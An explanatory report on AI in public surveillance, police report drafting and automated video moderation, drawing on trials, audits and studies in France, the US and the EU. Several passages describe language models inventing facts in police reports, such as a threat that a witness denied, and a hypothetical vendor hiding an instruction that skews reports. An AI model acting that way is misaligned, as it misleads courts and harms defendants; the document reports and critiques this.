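At Vaires-sur-Marne, the Olympic rowing site, the software flagged two police patrols entering a closed area. The committee asked the police whether the software had missed any other patrols. Nobody had checked, although it was easy to do. The police then checked and found that it had missed none. This was a good result, but the test was very small.

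Staged events would have been another way to measure misses. The committee wanted staff to leave bags on platforms, walk into closed zones and simulate fires. RATP had considered using its own employees to test crowd detection in a closed station, but dropped the idea because it wasn't sure the law allowed it. The trial's strict limits protected the public but made it harder to learn whether the software worked.

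### What the alerts led to

Very few alerts led to action on the ground. The Paris police made one intervention because of the software, at Vaires-sur-Marne, and SNCF made seven. RATP passed 62 cases to its control room, a few of which led to action on the ground. The police and SNCF together committed about €460,000, or roughly €57,500 for each of their eight interventions. That figure overstates what a permanent system would cost, since a trial has setup costs but runs for only a few days at a time.

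The Olympics were also a poor test because so many police officers, soldiers and volunteers were on the streets that the software had little to add. One camera watched a side entrance that officers were already guarding. Vaires-sur-Marne was different because it included a large empty area that patrols could not cover but could reach quickly by bicycle. SNCF left the software off in stations where nobody could have arrived in time, since an alert about a person crossing the tracks is useless if the nearest guard is several minutes away.

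The committee called the operational value limited but real, which seems fair for intrusion detection. RATP halved its response time, measured from the alert. One SNCF alert led police to stop a person who had been on the Eurostar tracks at the Gare du Nord. Five of SNCF's six video operators wanted the trials to continue. An officer in Paris, however, told the committee that the software was perhaps the future but not the present.

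### From a temporary trial to 2030

The committee also assessed the trial's effect on civil liberties and concluded that, as it stood, neither its design nor its use infringed them. It found no biometric processing, no use outside the permitted events and no discriminatory choice of sites. One incident supports its view that operators were careful. When something damaged fibre-optic cables on three nights during the Games, the police considered using the intrusion detector but doubted that the law allowed it. Officers watched the footage instead and found that a stone marten had caused the damage.

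The committee recorded one failure. The police signed the order for the start of the Olympics on time but published it five days late, which made it harder to challenge in court.

This finding covers a narrow trial, mostly of one product, and the committee said the results allowed no general verdict on AI in video surveillance. Almost nobody complained, but this is weak evidence of public approval, because the posters were often no bigger than a sheet of office paper and SNCF's web page about the trial had 32 visitors during the Olympics. In a survey of 1,005 people, 81 per cent supported AI cameras that detect risky situations without recognising anyone, and 62 per cent thought AI would make general surveillance commonplace. About one in five said they knew exactly what the trial was.

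Senators reviewed the same evidence in the Sénat's *Vidéoprotection algorithmique, sécurité privée* (2025). They found the results too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it. They recommended a longer trial that would also cover clearly defined high-risk places when no big event was taking place, with better training for staff and better information for the public. They wanted to keep the ban on facial recognition and to exclude some places, such as the inside of vehicles, from the longer trial.

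La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, told the committee that the Games were a pretext for introducing the technology, and that each step would make the next easier. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, worried that operators would obey the software instead of looking for themselves, and that cameras would replace staff on the ground. Both groups argued that analysing people's silhouettes or gait is biometric processing, a view the committee did not share.

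The trial gives little support to the fear that operators will simply obey the software, because staff dismissed nearly everything it flagged. The prediction of gradual expansion has proved much more accurate. The trial was due to end in March 2025. Parliament first tried to extend it through a transport security bill, but the Constitutional Council struck out the extension in April 2025 because it was unrelated to the rest of the bill (La Quadrature du Net, 2025). A later law extended the trial to 2027 in view of the 2030 Winter Olympics.

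In 2026 the government proposed another extension in a public order bill called RIPOST. By July the bill no longer contained the article on cameras, and the government restored it through the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 907* (2026). Parliament passed the bill that month, and on 14 August the Constitutional Council upheld most of it, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). The bill is now law, and La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) reports that its Article 50 extends the trial to 2030.

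The new law also covers more places than the old one, which allowed the software only around particular events and the transport serving them. It can now also run in and around buildings and public places that face a risk of terrorism or serious violence, either permanently or because of exceptional circumstances. The interior minister draws up the list of these places, which was still unknown in September. According to La Quadrature du Net, an authorisation can last three months and the authorities can renew it for as long as the threat persists. The group fears that this will make the surveillance almost permanent, and points out that officials have already found Taylor Swift concerts and football matches risky enough to qualify.

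The government argues that longer use in more ordinary settings will give a fairer test, and the 2024 results support that. Its amendment kept the ban on facial recognition but opened the trial to events of a political nature, giving an international summit as the example. Some opponents tabled an amendment to keep the software out of political and trade union demonstrations. A longer trial will teach little more about reliability unless somebody counts the events the software misses this time. La Quadrature du Net says it is unclear whether the evaluation committee will return.

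### Guns that are not guns

Cannes was the only one of the four French operators to test weapon detection. The others didn't because Wintics thought its own version wasn't good enough. During the festival, the software raised alerts about people who stretched out an arm or scratched their nose, and it missed guns that police officers wore close to the body. At the Christmas market, with better-placed cameras, it found soldiers' rifles and toy pistols. Officers went out for only one alert, which was for a blunt katana won at the funfair.

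None of these weapons was a threat, and a more accurate detector would not have changed that. Where soldiers patrol and children carry toy guns, most of the guns in view are harmless. A camera also can't detect a weapon inside a coat, so an alert may come only after the attacker has drawn it.

American schools use similar software. On the evening of 20 October 2025, a system made by Omnilert flagged a 16-year-old pupil who was holding a crumpled bag of Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Police officers made him kneel, handcuffed and searched him, and found no weapon.

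Several people had handled the alert before the police arrived. Omnilert told the BBC that its own review team had looked at the image, taken the object for a gun and passed the alert to the school district's safety team. The district's security staff then reviewed the alert, saw there was no weapon and cancelled it. Not realising this, the principal reported the matter to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct for support.

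The first human check repeated the software's mistake. The second corrected it, but the response went ahead because the warning had already spread to people who did not see the cancellation. An extra reviewer would not necessarily have helped. A rule against calling the police until security staff confirm the alert probably would have, though it would also delay the response to a real gun. Omnilert said that its system had operated as designed, which is true in the sense that the software and reviewers were meant to pass on possible guns quickly, and did. A later section covers how well reviewers catch errors in general.

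### When the software has to judge conduct

Anyone who walked up to the pupil could have checked whether he was holding a gun. An alert that somebody is "suspicious" is harder to check because it depends on what the observer considers normal for that place and hour. Two honest operators can watch the same man look into three parked cars and disagree about whether he is suspicious. Without an agreed answer, nobody can calculate the system's precision or recall.

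Many detectors combine observation with judgement. Labelling an object "abandoned" involves a guess about its owner, who may be standing just outside the picture. French law mostly avoided the harder judgements by listing eight physical events, and the software did not analyse behaviour or emotions. Staff soon wanted it to detect more. An RATP agent would have liked it to spot unlicensed street sellers, and SNCF operators asked for detection of violent acts and automatic searches for people.

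An earlier trial in London shows the mistakes a system can make when it has to detect conduct. From October 2022 to September 2023, Transport for London ran 11 detection algorithms on cameras at Willesden Green Underground station. WIRED, which obtained documents about the trial, reported in February 2024 that the software had raised more than 44,000 alerts and sent about 19,000 of them to station staff in real time. The software flagged children who followed their parents through the ticket gates as possible fare dodgers, and it could not tell folding bicycles, which passengers may bring in, from ordinary ones.

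The designers also wanted to detect aggression but had too little footage to train on. They settled for detecting raised arms, which are common in aggressive people but also in people waving to a friend or surrendering to an attacker. An alert to staff labelled "aggression" would greatly overstate what the software had detected.

The purpose of the trial also shifted. Transport for London at first blurred faces in the images, but about six months in it decided to stop blurring those of people it suspected of not paying. About 26,000 of the alerts concerned fare evasion, so a system that might have helped passengers who fell or became ill mostly flagged people at the ticket gates.

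French shops have gone further than French stations. Veesion sells software that analyses customers' movements for signs of theft. In June 2024 the judge for urgent cases at the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, refused to suspend the data protection authority's finding that the product broke the rules. Shops still use such software widely, according to La Quadrature du Net, and in 2026 a proposal to legalise it was left out of the RIPOST law.

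With a video language model, a customer can request these judgements simply by asking for an alert about anyone suspicious. Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) tested how models respond to this kind of request in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*. They collected 928 videos that owners of Amazon's Ring cameras had shared publicly, and recorded what happened in each one, the apparent gender and skin tone of the people in it, and the make-up of the neighbourhood. They then asked GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet whether a crime was happening and whether someone should call the police.

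About 39 per cent of the videos showed a crime. The models almost always answered that there was none or that they couldn't tell, yet they recommended calling the police for between 20 and 45 per cent of the videos, depending on the model. A caller may reasonably want the police when there is no crime, for example because a stranger is injured or a man is trying door handles. But the recommendations did not match the crimes well. The models also disagreed about similar incidents, so whether the police came for the same visitor could depend on which camera the homeowner had bought.

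Some of the models were also less likely to recommend calling the police in mostly white neighbourhoods, after the researchers controlled for other factors, including what happened in the video. The models did not receive the location, so they must have responded to something in the picture that differs between neighbourhoods, such as the houses or front gardens, but the study could not identify it. The skin tone of the people on camera made no significant difference. A company that tested only for bias by skin tone could therefore have approved a product that sent more police to some neighbourhoods than to others.

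People tend to share clips that worry them, so the videos were not typical of what a doorbell records. The models would presumably recommend calling the police much less often for an ordinary day of neighbours and deliveries, but they would also process far more of those days, and the base-rate problem would return. If a model recommended calling the police for one harmless visit in 1,000, a million doorbells with ten visits a day would produce 10,000 unnecessary recommendations daily.

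All three models are several generations old, and the exact rates probably no longer hold. Better visual recognition should reduce the number of missed crimes. It might not make models agree about when a stranger on a porch warrants a police visit, because that disagreement was not only about what the video showed. A seller could check by putting both questions to Gemini 4 Argon for all 928 videos, which would cost about $25 at the price Zhang and colleagues paid to have it answer questions from a sparse overview of each clip.

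## AI reports from body cameras and their use as evidence

Software in hundreds of American police departments can now turn an officer's body camera recording into the first draft of a police report. Prosecutors use these reports to decide on charges and negotiate pleas. Nearly all criminal convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas, so the report is often the main account behind a conviction, as Fradella and White (2026) point out in *AI is writing police reports*. When a defendant pleads guilty, no lawyer questions the officer about the report in front of a jury.

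### From the recording to the courtroom

The best-known product is Draft One, made by Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police. The officer selects a recording, and a speech recogniser transcribes the audio. A language model then rewrites the transcript as a first-person narrative in the style of a police report, leaving bracketed gaps for details it lacks. The officer fills or deletes the gaps, corrects mistakes, signs a statement confirming the review, and pastes the text into the department's records system. A prosecutor reads the report and, if there are charges, the defence lawyer gets a copy. The officer may reread it months later before testifying.

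Axon published a sample draft with *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives*, its own study of Draft One. In the sample, an officer stops a driver for speeding in a school zone. The model could include the reason for the stop because the officer said it aloud. It left a gap for how the officer measured the speed, which it had no way to determine.

The same sample includes the statement that the driver "acknowledged the infraction", which is an admission. A driver who says "sorry, I didn't know" may only be being polite to an armed officer, and a reader of the report can't tell whether the driver was admitting fault. The digital rights group EFF raises the same worry about a suspect who keeps saying "yeah" to show he is listening.

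Draft One processed only audio when EFF examined it in July 2025, so its drafts left out anything the officer saw but nobody mentioned, such as a passenger silently pushing a bag under a car seat. The transcript can also include spoken claims that the video contradicts. If an officer shouts "stop resisting," those words appear in the transcript even if the video shows a man lying still.

In December 2026, Fradella and White still described Draft One as working from audio. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, some rival products have officers type in facts, others have them answer spoken questions, and some that work from body cameras analyse the video as well as the sound. Video would fill some of the gaps and could contradict what the officer said. It would also introduce the errors that video language models make, and night footage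 from a moving, chest-mounted camera is hard for any model to interpret.

Speech recognition also introduces errors. Recognisers do much worse on African American English and some accents, as Stanley (2024) notes in *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*. He also cites customers who found that Draft One worked poorly on long interviews, car chases and recordings from loud places. If a recogniser gets 95 per cent of words right, the transcript of a ten-minute conversation at 150 words a minute will have 75 wrong words. In a raw transcript, many of these would look garbled, and a reader would know to check them. The language model turns the transcript into fluent prose, which removes the garbled passages but keeps some of the mistakes.

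### Drafts that disappear

EFF requested records from police departments and read Axon's manuals to find out whether anyone could check how officers use the software. It found that Draft One did not save its drafts, so once the officer copied the text and closed the window, nobody could tell which sentences the model had written. An Axon product manager said in a recorded discussion that the software discarded drafts "by design", because the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers and for prosecutors.

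Another Axon employee defended the decision not to save drafts by pointing out that an officer using a word processor doesn't have to keep every draft either. EFF replies that a Draft One report, unlike a word processor document, has two contributors, and only the officer can testify. That seems right, because an officer can blame the software for a false statement in a report, and without the draft neither an honest officer nor an officer's accusers can prove which of the two wrote it.

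Some departments could not list their AI-assisted reports. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, one of the customers Axon promoted most, told EFF that the reports were "not searchable". The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, requires a disclosure at the bottom of each AI-assisted report, so it could search for the words "draft one" and found more than 3,000 from December 2024 to March 2025. When police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled to answer a journalist's request, an Axon representative first told them there was no filter for such reports, then exported the list from the company's internal data.

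Axon's logs recorded when an officer requested a draft or signed the acknowledgement, but not how much of the draft the officer changed. Supervisors would need to know this, but they couldn't tell from the logs whether an officer had rewritten every line or changed nothing.

Axon told Ars Technica in 2025 that Draft One would keep evolving, including as laws change. In December 2025, EFF reported that the software still erased the drafts. California has required police to keep them since January 2026, so police there can't lawfully use the version EFF examined. In August 2026, Stanley still described the product as designed to hide the role of AI.

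### Does it save time?

In one survey cited by the Federation of American Scientists, 62 per cent of officers spent more than two hours a day on reports. Axon and its competitor Truleo have claimed that AI can cut this time by 80 to 90 per cent, which would be a strong argument for the software if it were true.

The best test so far is a randomised trial in Manchester, New Hampshire, whose police department was the first to try Draft One. Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, and his colleagues gave the software to only some officers and compared how long the two groups took from starting a report to filing it. The trial covered 85 officers and 755 reports, which took nearly an hour each. Officers with Draft One were no faster. They spent less time typing, but used the time saved to remove irrelevant material, correct mistakes and add facts that the draft had left out, according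 to Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026), which quotes an investigation by Forbes.

A trial of this size would have shown a saving of half an hour per report, but it probably can't rule out a saving of a few minutes, because reports vary so much in length.

| Where | Kind of evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Manchester, New Hampshire | Randomised trial with time stamps | No saving |
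| Anchorage, Alaska | Three-month trial, police leaders' judgement | No significant saving |
| Study of a different AI tool, 2025 | Independent study | 18.5 minutes longer per incident |
| Fort Collins, Colorado | A sergeant's estimate | Nearly 70 per cent less writing time |
| Heber City, Utah | A sergeant's estimate | 6 to 8 hours saved a week |

Anchorage's deputy police chief told a local broadcaster that reviewing the AI drafts took as much time as generating them had saved. According to EFF, he also complained that if officers "saw something but didn't say it", the draft would leave it out. Anchorage and Manchester both stopped using the product.

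The Fort Collins estimate, from a CNN story on the ABC17 News website, deserves some weight because a sergeant knows his own job and the software may suit some kinds of report better than others. But most officers in Manchester also thought that Draft One had made them faster, and the time stamps showed that it hadn't. The ACLU of Oregon, which also summarises the 2025 study, suggests that time seems to pass more quickly because working with a new tool is more interesting than typing. Another explanation is that editing takes less effort than writing, even when it takes as long. That would help a tired officer, but it wouldn't free up time for patrol.

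Axon's newer product, Form One, fills in the boxes on police forms. Lafayette tested it for seven months, and Forbes obtained officers' emails about it. One officer wrote that a form that used to take 30 seconds now took three minutes because of errors. Others complained of wrong names and number plates, even when someone had stated them clearly on the recording. Axon replied that Lafayette had early access to an unfinished tool.

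### Are the reports any good?

Axon's study compared 59 reports that officers wrote alone with 59 that officers wrote with Draft One. The 24 reviewers had backgrounds in policing, criminal law or equity and inclusion, and did not know which reports officers had written with Draft One. Two reviewers scored each report from 1 to 5 on five qualities.

| Quality | Officer alone | Officer with Draft One |
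|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 3.73 | 3.83 |
| Neutrality | 4.12 | 4.13 |
| Objectivity | 4.11 | 4.12 |
| Terminology | 3.97 | 4.20 |
| Coherence | 3.75 | 4.05 |

Only the last two differences were statistically significant. Axon also counted words for vigorous physical action in descriptions of suspects, such as "run" instead of "walk", and found fewer of them in the Draft One reports. The company suggests that calmer wording may better protect the presumption of innocence. That is possible, but "walk" is inaccurate if the suspect ran.

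Axon's study did not score accuracy. Its completeness score measures only how complete a report looks, because a reviewer can't tell from the report that it leaves out a witness. Axon matched the reports by type of incident and length but did not assign the software to officers at random, and officers who choose to use a new writing tool may write differently from those who don't.

In a 2026 study that included questions about accuracy, researchers, again including Adams, gave 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One, to 92 senior officers with an average of 22 years' experience approving reports. The officers were no better than chance at telling which reports involved AI. They rated the AI-assisted reports no better overall and significantly worse on accuracy. The estimated effect would move a typical report from the 50th percentile to the 36th. The AI-assisted reports also used longer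 words and were harder to read, which is hard to reconcile with Axon's claim that Draft One's language is more accessible to all readers.

The accuracy result is suggestive but not strong. The study tested five qualities, so even if AI affected none of them, there would be up to a 23 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁵) that at least one would show a statistically significant difference. The accuracy result was only narrowly significant (p = 0.038), and it reflects how accurate a report seemed to an experienced reader.

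Comparing finished reports with the recordings would measure accuracy more directly. The police department in Boulder, Colorado, tried this in a monthly audit. Checking takes time, and departments buy the product to save time, but a department could check a random 20 reports a month with a few days' work.

Language models have improved a great deal since the Manchester trial, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes in turning a transcript into prose. But they can't recover details that nobody said aloud, and officers still have to read the draft.

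### The frog and the knife

An AI-drafted police report in Heber City stated that an officer had turned into a frog. The software had treated dialogue from *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing in the background, as part of the incident. The officer corrected the draft, and the error received international news coverage.

An absurd error in an AI-drafted report, such as a claim that an officer turned into a frog, is harmless because no officer would sign it. Plausible errors are harder to catch. If a batch of drafts contains ten absurd errors and ten plausible ones, and officers catch all the absurd errors and six of the plausible ones, the four that reach the prosecutor are all plausible. Review by officers therefore removes the errors that would embarrass the department but can miss some that could mislead a court.

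In October 2026, ABC News in Australia reported such an error, which Fradella and White describe. An officer tried Draft One on a past case involving a person with a hidden firearm. The draft included a claim that this person had previously threatened a woman's life. According to the officer, the woman said on the recording that there had been "no threats or anything like that". The officer caught the error because the exercise was meant to find errors. In a live case, such a claim about someone with a gun could persuade a judge to refuse bail.

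Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested three kinds of AI technology for writing police reports and found similar mistakes. In one assault case, the model received information that nobody had taken the victim to a medical facility, with no reason given, but its report said the victim had refused to go. A defence lawyer could use this unsupported claim to argue that the injuries were slight, or a prosecutor might take it as a sign that the victim would not cooperate.

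The researchers then asked experienced officers to correct finished reports containing planted errors, which included invented facts, omissions and events in the wrong order. The officers missed many of them, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. The project's organiser qualifies this result in the Federation of American Scientists' memo, because it came from a university exercise and nobody had trained the officers to edit AI text. The reports were also prewritten, so the officers couldn't rely on memories of having been there. Officers who had attended the incident might well notice a false statement about a knife, but they would be less likely to notice that the software had changed who spoke first.

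Axon offers departments a setting that plants absurd sentences in draft reports, such as one about a flying squirrel, to check that officers read them. Its chief executive conceded that most agencies didn't want it. An officer who only skims can spot a squirrel, so the test catches people who don't read at all but reveals little about how carefully the others read. Planting a wrong time or name would test that, provided that the software removed any planted errors the officer missed and did so before the report went out. Axon also told the Frederick police about a bug that had let officers bypass the controls meant to stop them submitting drafts unread. This had happened at least three times.

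Even an error that has nothing to do with the charge can ruin a case. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which covers Seattle, described an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who was never at the scene. An officer who signs such a report certifies something false, and defence lawyers can bring it up for years whenever that officer testifies.

### What the officer remembers

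Stanley's main objection would apply even if the drafts contained no errors. Later information can change what a person remembers, so he wants officers to give their account before they see any recording of the incident. An officer's memory and a recording are separate pieces of evidence, so each supports the other when they agree. If the officer remembers something only from reading a summary of the recording, the agreement adds no evidence.

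A draft could also help a dishonest officer. Suppose an officer searches a car without a good reason, and the microphone picks up a passenger mentioning drugs, which the officer did not hear at the time. The draft puts the remark before the search, which makes the search look justified.

Some police users see it as an advantage that AI drafts can include details the officer doesn't remember. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2024) quotes an Oklahoma City sergeant who was impressed that his draft contained a fact he didn't remember hearing. Officers forget things under stress, and a complete and correct report is better than an incomplete one. But because the report is written in the first person, the sergeant would be signing a statement about something he did not remember, and a lawyer who asked him about it in court would learn only what the recording contains. Attributing such details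 to the recording, with wording such as "on the recording, another officer says", would keep the fact and make its origin clear.

No one knows how often drafts change officers' memories. The studies of Draft One measured time and quality, and the evidence that memory changes easily comes from other settings. To keep drafts from influencing memory, Stanley proposes that officers first dictate an account of what they remember. Software would then transcribe and tidy it, and the department would keep the audio. This might also save time, since speaking is faster than typing.

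He also discusses the legal scholar Andrew Ferguson's argument that having to write down the reasons for a stop or a search reminds officers of the legal limits on their power. Axon's sample partly addresses this concern by leaving a gap for the officer to justify giving a warning instead of a ticket. But officers can easily delete a gap, and Fradella and White report that officers in Warren, Michigan, had to write as little as a tenth of some narratives themselves.

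### What the seller wants in the report

Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, argues that the companies selling AI report-writing tools have an interest in what the reports contain. He cites an old training slide from Vigilant Solutions, which makes number plate readers, that recommended police leave the equipment out of their reports if they could. Motorola Solutions bought Vigilant in 2019 and now also sells an AI report writer. Axon sells plate readers, drones and Tasers, and a report that describes a Taser failing to stop somebody is bad for its business.

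A company could influence reports without persuading thousands of officers, by adding a sentence to the model's instructions, which customers don't see. Stanley doubts that any of the companies does this yet, and compares the risk to the Volkswagen scandal, in which carmakers hid software that cheated on emissions tests.

The slide shows that the motive is real, but the rest is conjecture. An outsider could test it without seeing the instructions by running the same transcript twice, the second time with one company's product name replaced by a competitor's, and comparing the drafts. Axon says it has tuned Draft One to stick to the facts. A few hundred such pairs would support or contradict that claim, and a police department could require the test before buying.

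### Disclosure laws and prosecutors' refusals

Utah passed a law in 2025 that requires a disclaimer on any police report that includes AI-generated text, and makes the officer certify that he or she has checked it for accuracy. California went further with a law known as SB 524, in force since 1 January 2026. According to the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), a department that uses AI for a report must

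- state on every page that AI wrote the report fully or in part, and name each program
- have the author sign to confirm the contents
- keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report
- record who used the software and which recordings it processed

The law also bars suppliers from selling or sharing the information they receive, and provides that an AI draft is not the officer's own statement.

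Keeping the first draft solves much of the problem that EFF found. If the draft says there were no threats and the signed report says there were, the officer made the change and has to explain it. If the draft already described threats that never happened, the officer failed to catch an error, which is a lesser fault. Honest officers benefit as much as defendants do. However, an officer can request several drafts of the same incident, and the law preserves only the first.

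Disclaimers are a weaker safeguard. A prosecutor who receives 50 reports a week with the same sentence on every page will soon stop noticing it, and the sentence doesn't show which parts the software wrote. It does make the reports easy to find, as Palm Beach County showed, which is necessary for auditing them.

Some prosecutors have acted without waiting for a law. In 2024, King County's chief deputy prosecutor, Daniel Clark, told police that his office would not accept narratives written with the help of AI. Clark expressed no fear of the technology and hoped it would soon become reliable enough. Other prosecutors have issued warnings instead of bans. Jones (2026) reports in *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* that a small but growing number of departments in the state use the tools, and that the prosecutor for Wayne County, which includes Detroit, has urged caution. In November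 2026, the county attorney's office for Phoenix emailed police agencies about disclosing AI in their narratives, according to Grigg (2026) in *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*.

Prosecutors are well placed to set conditions on the use of AI reports, because a report that the local prosecutor rejects is useless to the police. They also have reason to be careful. Fair and Just Prosecution, a group of reform-minded prosecutors, advised its members in 2025 to prepare for the legal disputes that the reports would cause. One concerns *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), in which the Supreme Court required prosecutors to give the defence any evidence they hold that favours the defendant. Stanley thinks this duty might extend to the AI draft, the supplier's instructions to the model and the model's error rates. If courts agree, a supplier that erases drafts could put convictions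 in its customers' cases at risk.

### Machine output before a jury

In a criminal trial, the rule against hearsay usually keeps the prosecution from showing the jury the police report itself. The officer testifies instead and may reread the report to refresh their memory, so an AI draft can influence the trial without being part of the evidence.

In August 2025, the federal judiciary's rules committee published a proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 for public comment. Under the proposal, a judge could admit machine-generated evidence without an expert witness only if it met the standard for expert testimony, which requires sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. On the normal timetable, the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

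Such a rule would matter if a prosecutor wanted to show jurors an AI description of a clip, such as "a man runs from the shop holding a knife". The judge could ask how often the model describes knives that aren't there. But it would probably do little about police reports, because the officer adopts the text by signing it. It would also do little about a search tool that found the clip, because the prosecutor would play the clip itself for the jury.

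### The hours nobody watched

Detectives now use AI to decide what to look at. Longeye sells software that sifts case files for them. According to The Indiana Lawyer's *Detectives test out a potential crime-fighting partner* (2026), the company's Delépine said it had processed 25 million files for 35 law enforcement agencies so far in 2026, which he equated with about 34 years of detective work. Most of the cases have not yet reached a verdict, so courts have had little chance to examine how the software selects files.

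Suppose that police investigating a robbery collect a day's footage from 20 cameras, or 480 hours. A detective searches it for a man in a grey hoodie, gets 50 clips, decides that three of them show the suspect, and never opens the rest of the footage. The three clips may be genuine, but the defence lawyer wants to know what else the cameras recorded.

The other 47 clips may show different men in grey hoodies near the shop, any of whom might be the robber. These clips are the most useful to the defence, but a detective who was satisfied with three has no reason to save the others. The archive may also hold an alibi that the detective's search would not have returned, such as footage of the defendant at a bus stop across town without his hoodie.

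*Brady* requires prosecutors to hand over evidence that favours the defendant. This rule works badly for footage that hasn't been watched, because nobody knows whether it is favourable. Giving the defence all 480 hours would meet the formal duty, but a lawyer would need 12 working weeks to watch it at normal speed.

The evidence may be gone before a defence lawyer can ask for it. Flock's new default is to delete after seven days, so a lawyer whose client is arrested on the tenth day would be too late. Under *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), police violate the Constitution by losing evidence that might have helped a defendant only if they acted in bad faith, and an automatic deletion setting will rarely count as that. The search log could partly make up for the loss because it would record what the detective asked for. In *Generative Suspicion*, Resch urges defence lawyers to press for disclosure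 and to have AI-assisted evidence independently checked. California's new law won't help them, because its definition of AI covers software that drafts reports but not software that searches footage.

Detectives could fairly reply that they never watched all the footage before either, and never told the defence what they had skipped. Searchable footage could also help defendants more than it hurts them. At Stanley's estimate of about 10 cents an hour, indexing the 480 hours would cost $48, and a public defender could then search them for the bus stop in an afternoon. The defence would need the full footage soon enough after the arrest, and permission to run software over recordings of thousands of strangers unconnected to the case. Police who had searched the same recordings to find the defendant would have trouble explaining why the defence should not search them too. A judge could grant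 permission on condition that the lawyer deletes everything afterwards.

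## Automated decisions about uploaded video

Video platforms also use software to act on footage that nobody has watched, and a mistake can silence the person who uploaded it. Uploaders add more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, according to Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025). Watching each day's uploads once would take 90,000 people working eight-hour shifts, so the risk depends on how often the software is wrong and whether anyone can get a mistake corrected.

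### From upload to decision

Suppose a witness uploads a two-minute phone video of wounded people outside a hospital after an air strike, while a man shouts in Arabic.

The platform first computes a hash of the file, a short digital fingerprint, and checks it against a list of hashes of material it has already banned. YouTube uses hashes to block copies of known child sexual abuse and terrorist videos. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also matches near-identical copies. YouTube's separate copyright system, Content ID, lets the owner of a song or film block a matching upload or share in its earnings.

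Matching is fast, but a fingerprint doesn't show who posted a clip or why. If a platform has banned an armed group's footage of its own killings, a human rights group that posts the same footage as evidence will trigger the same match. If a clip is wrongly added to the list of banned fingerprints, the platform will also remove every later copy. Meta rechecks an entry when figures such as the rate of successful appeals look abnormal, according to its *Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025).

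The hospital video is new, so it matches nothing. Classifiers, which are models trained on examples that human reviewers have labelled, then score how likely the video is to break each of the platform's rules. They use the frames, the sound, the transcript and the caption. This video might score 0.9 for graphic violence and 0.3 for terrorism.

A platform can also give a language model its written policy and a video, and ask whether the video breaks the policy. When the policy changes, staff can edit the text instead of labelling thousands of new examples. The model could also apply an exception for documentary footage, which a gore detector cannot do. But like any video language model, it may misdescribe the scene, and some uploaders design videos to escape detection.

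The platform can leave the video up, limit it to adults, reduce its reach, remove it or send it to a human reviewer. Meta ranks the queue for human review by how severe the suspected violation is, how likely it is, and how fast the post is spreading. An uploader in the EU can appeal to the platform and, if that fails, take the dispute to an outside body whose decisions are not binding.

### Where to set the threshold

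Let *p* be the probability that the video breaks the rules, *H* the harm of leaving up a video that does, and *W* the harm of removing one that doesn't. Removal does less expected harm when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *W*, or *p* > *W* / (*W* + *H*)

The threshold is 0.5 if the two harms are equal, 0.8 if a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a missed violation, and 0.2 if the reverse is true. Platforms weigh the two harms whenever they set a threshold, even if nobody writes the weights down. The formula assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities, so that nine in ten videos with a score of 0.9 break the rules.

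Meta lowered its thresholds for automatic removal after the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023. The following month, its software removed an Instagram video of dead and injured people at al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City, then rejected the uploader's appeal because the classifier's score was high. No person had looked at the video at either stage. Meta restored it with a warning screen after the Oversight Board, which the company set up to review its moderation decisions, took up the case.

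Platforms can reduce a video's reach instead of removing it, and uploaders seldom contest this. In the first half of 2025, Instagram demoted about 3 million posts in the EU for reasons other than a fact-check and received 767 complaints. That is about one complaint for every 3,900 demotions, compared with about one for every ten removals. Most people probably never notice that fewer followers saw a post. Instagram lifted the demotion in about half of the 767 cases, so the low complaint rate doesn't mean that mistakes are rare.

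### What the platforms disclose

Most of the published figures on automated moderation exist because of the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024. It requires platforms to give a reason for each removal and to hear appeals. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must publish figures twice a year. The figures cover photos, comments and text as well as video, and few companies report video separately.

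| Platform and period | Removals | Automated | Corrections or checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, EU, first half of 2025 | 14.3 million | 86% | 37% of appealed removals restored |
| TikTok, EU, second half of 2025 | 112 million | 93.8% | 97.6% of automated removals confirmed correct |
| TikTok, worldwide, last quarter of 2025 | 175 million (videos only) | 87% | 4.8% restored |

The TikTok figures come from Global Dating Insights and from Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed about 104 million items in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1 per cent of them without human review.

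Comparing removal totals over time can mislead. TikTok removed 27.8 million items in the EU in the first half of 2025, according to TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025). The next total reported was 112 million, but it included comments for the first time, which probably explains much of the increase.

Even a small error rate means many errors on a large platform. If 2.4 per cent of TikTok's automated removals in the second half of 2025 were wrong, the platform wrongly removed about 2.5 million items, or nearly 14,000 a day.

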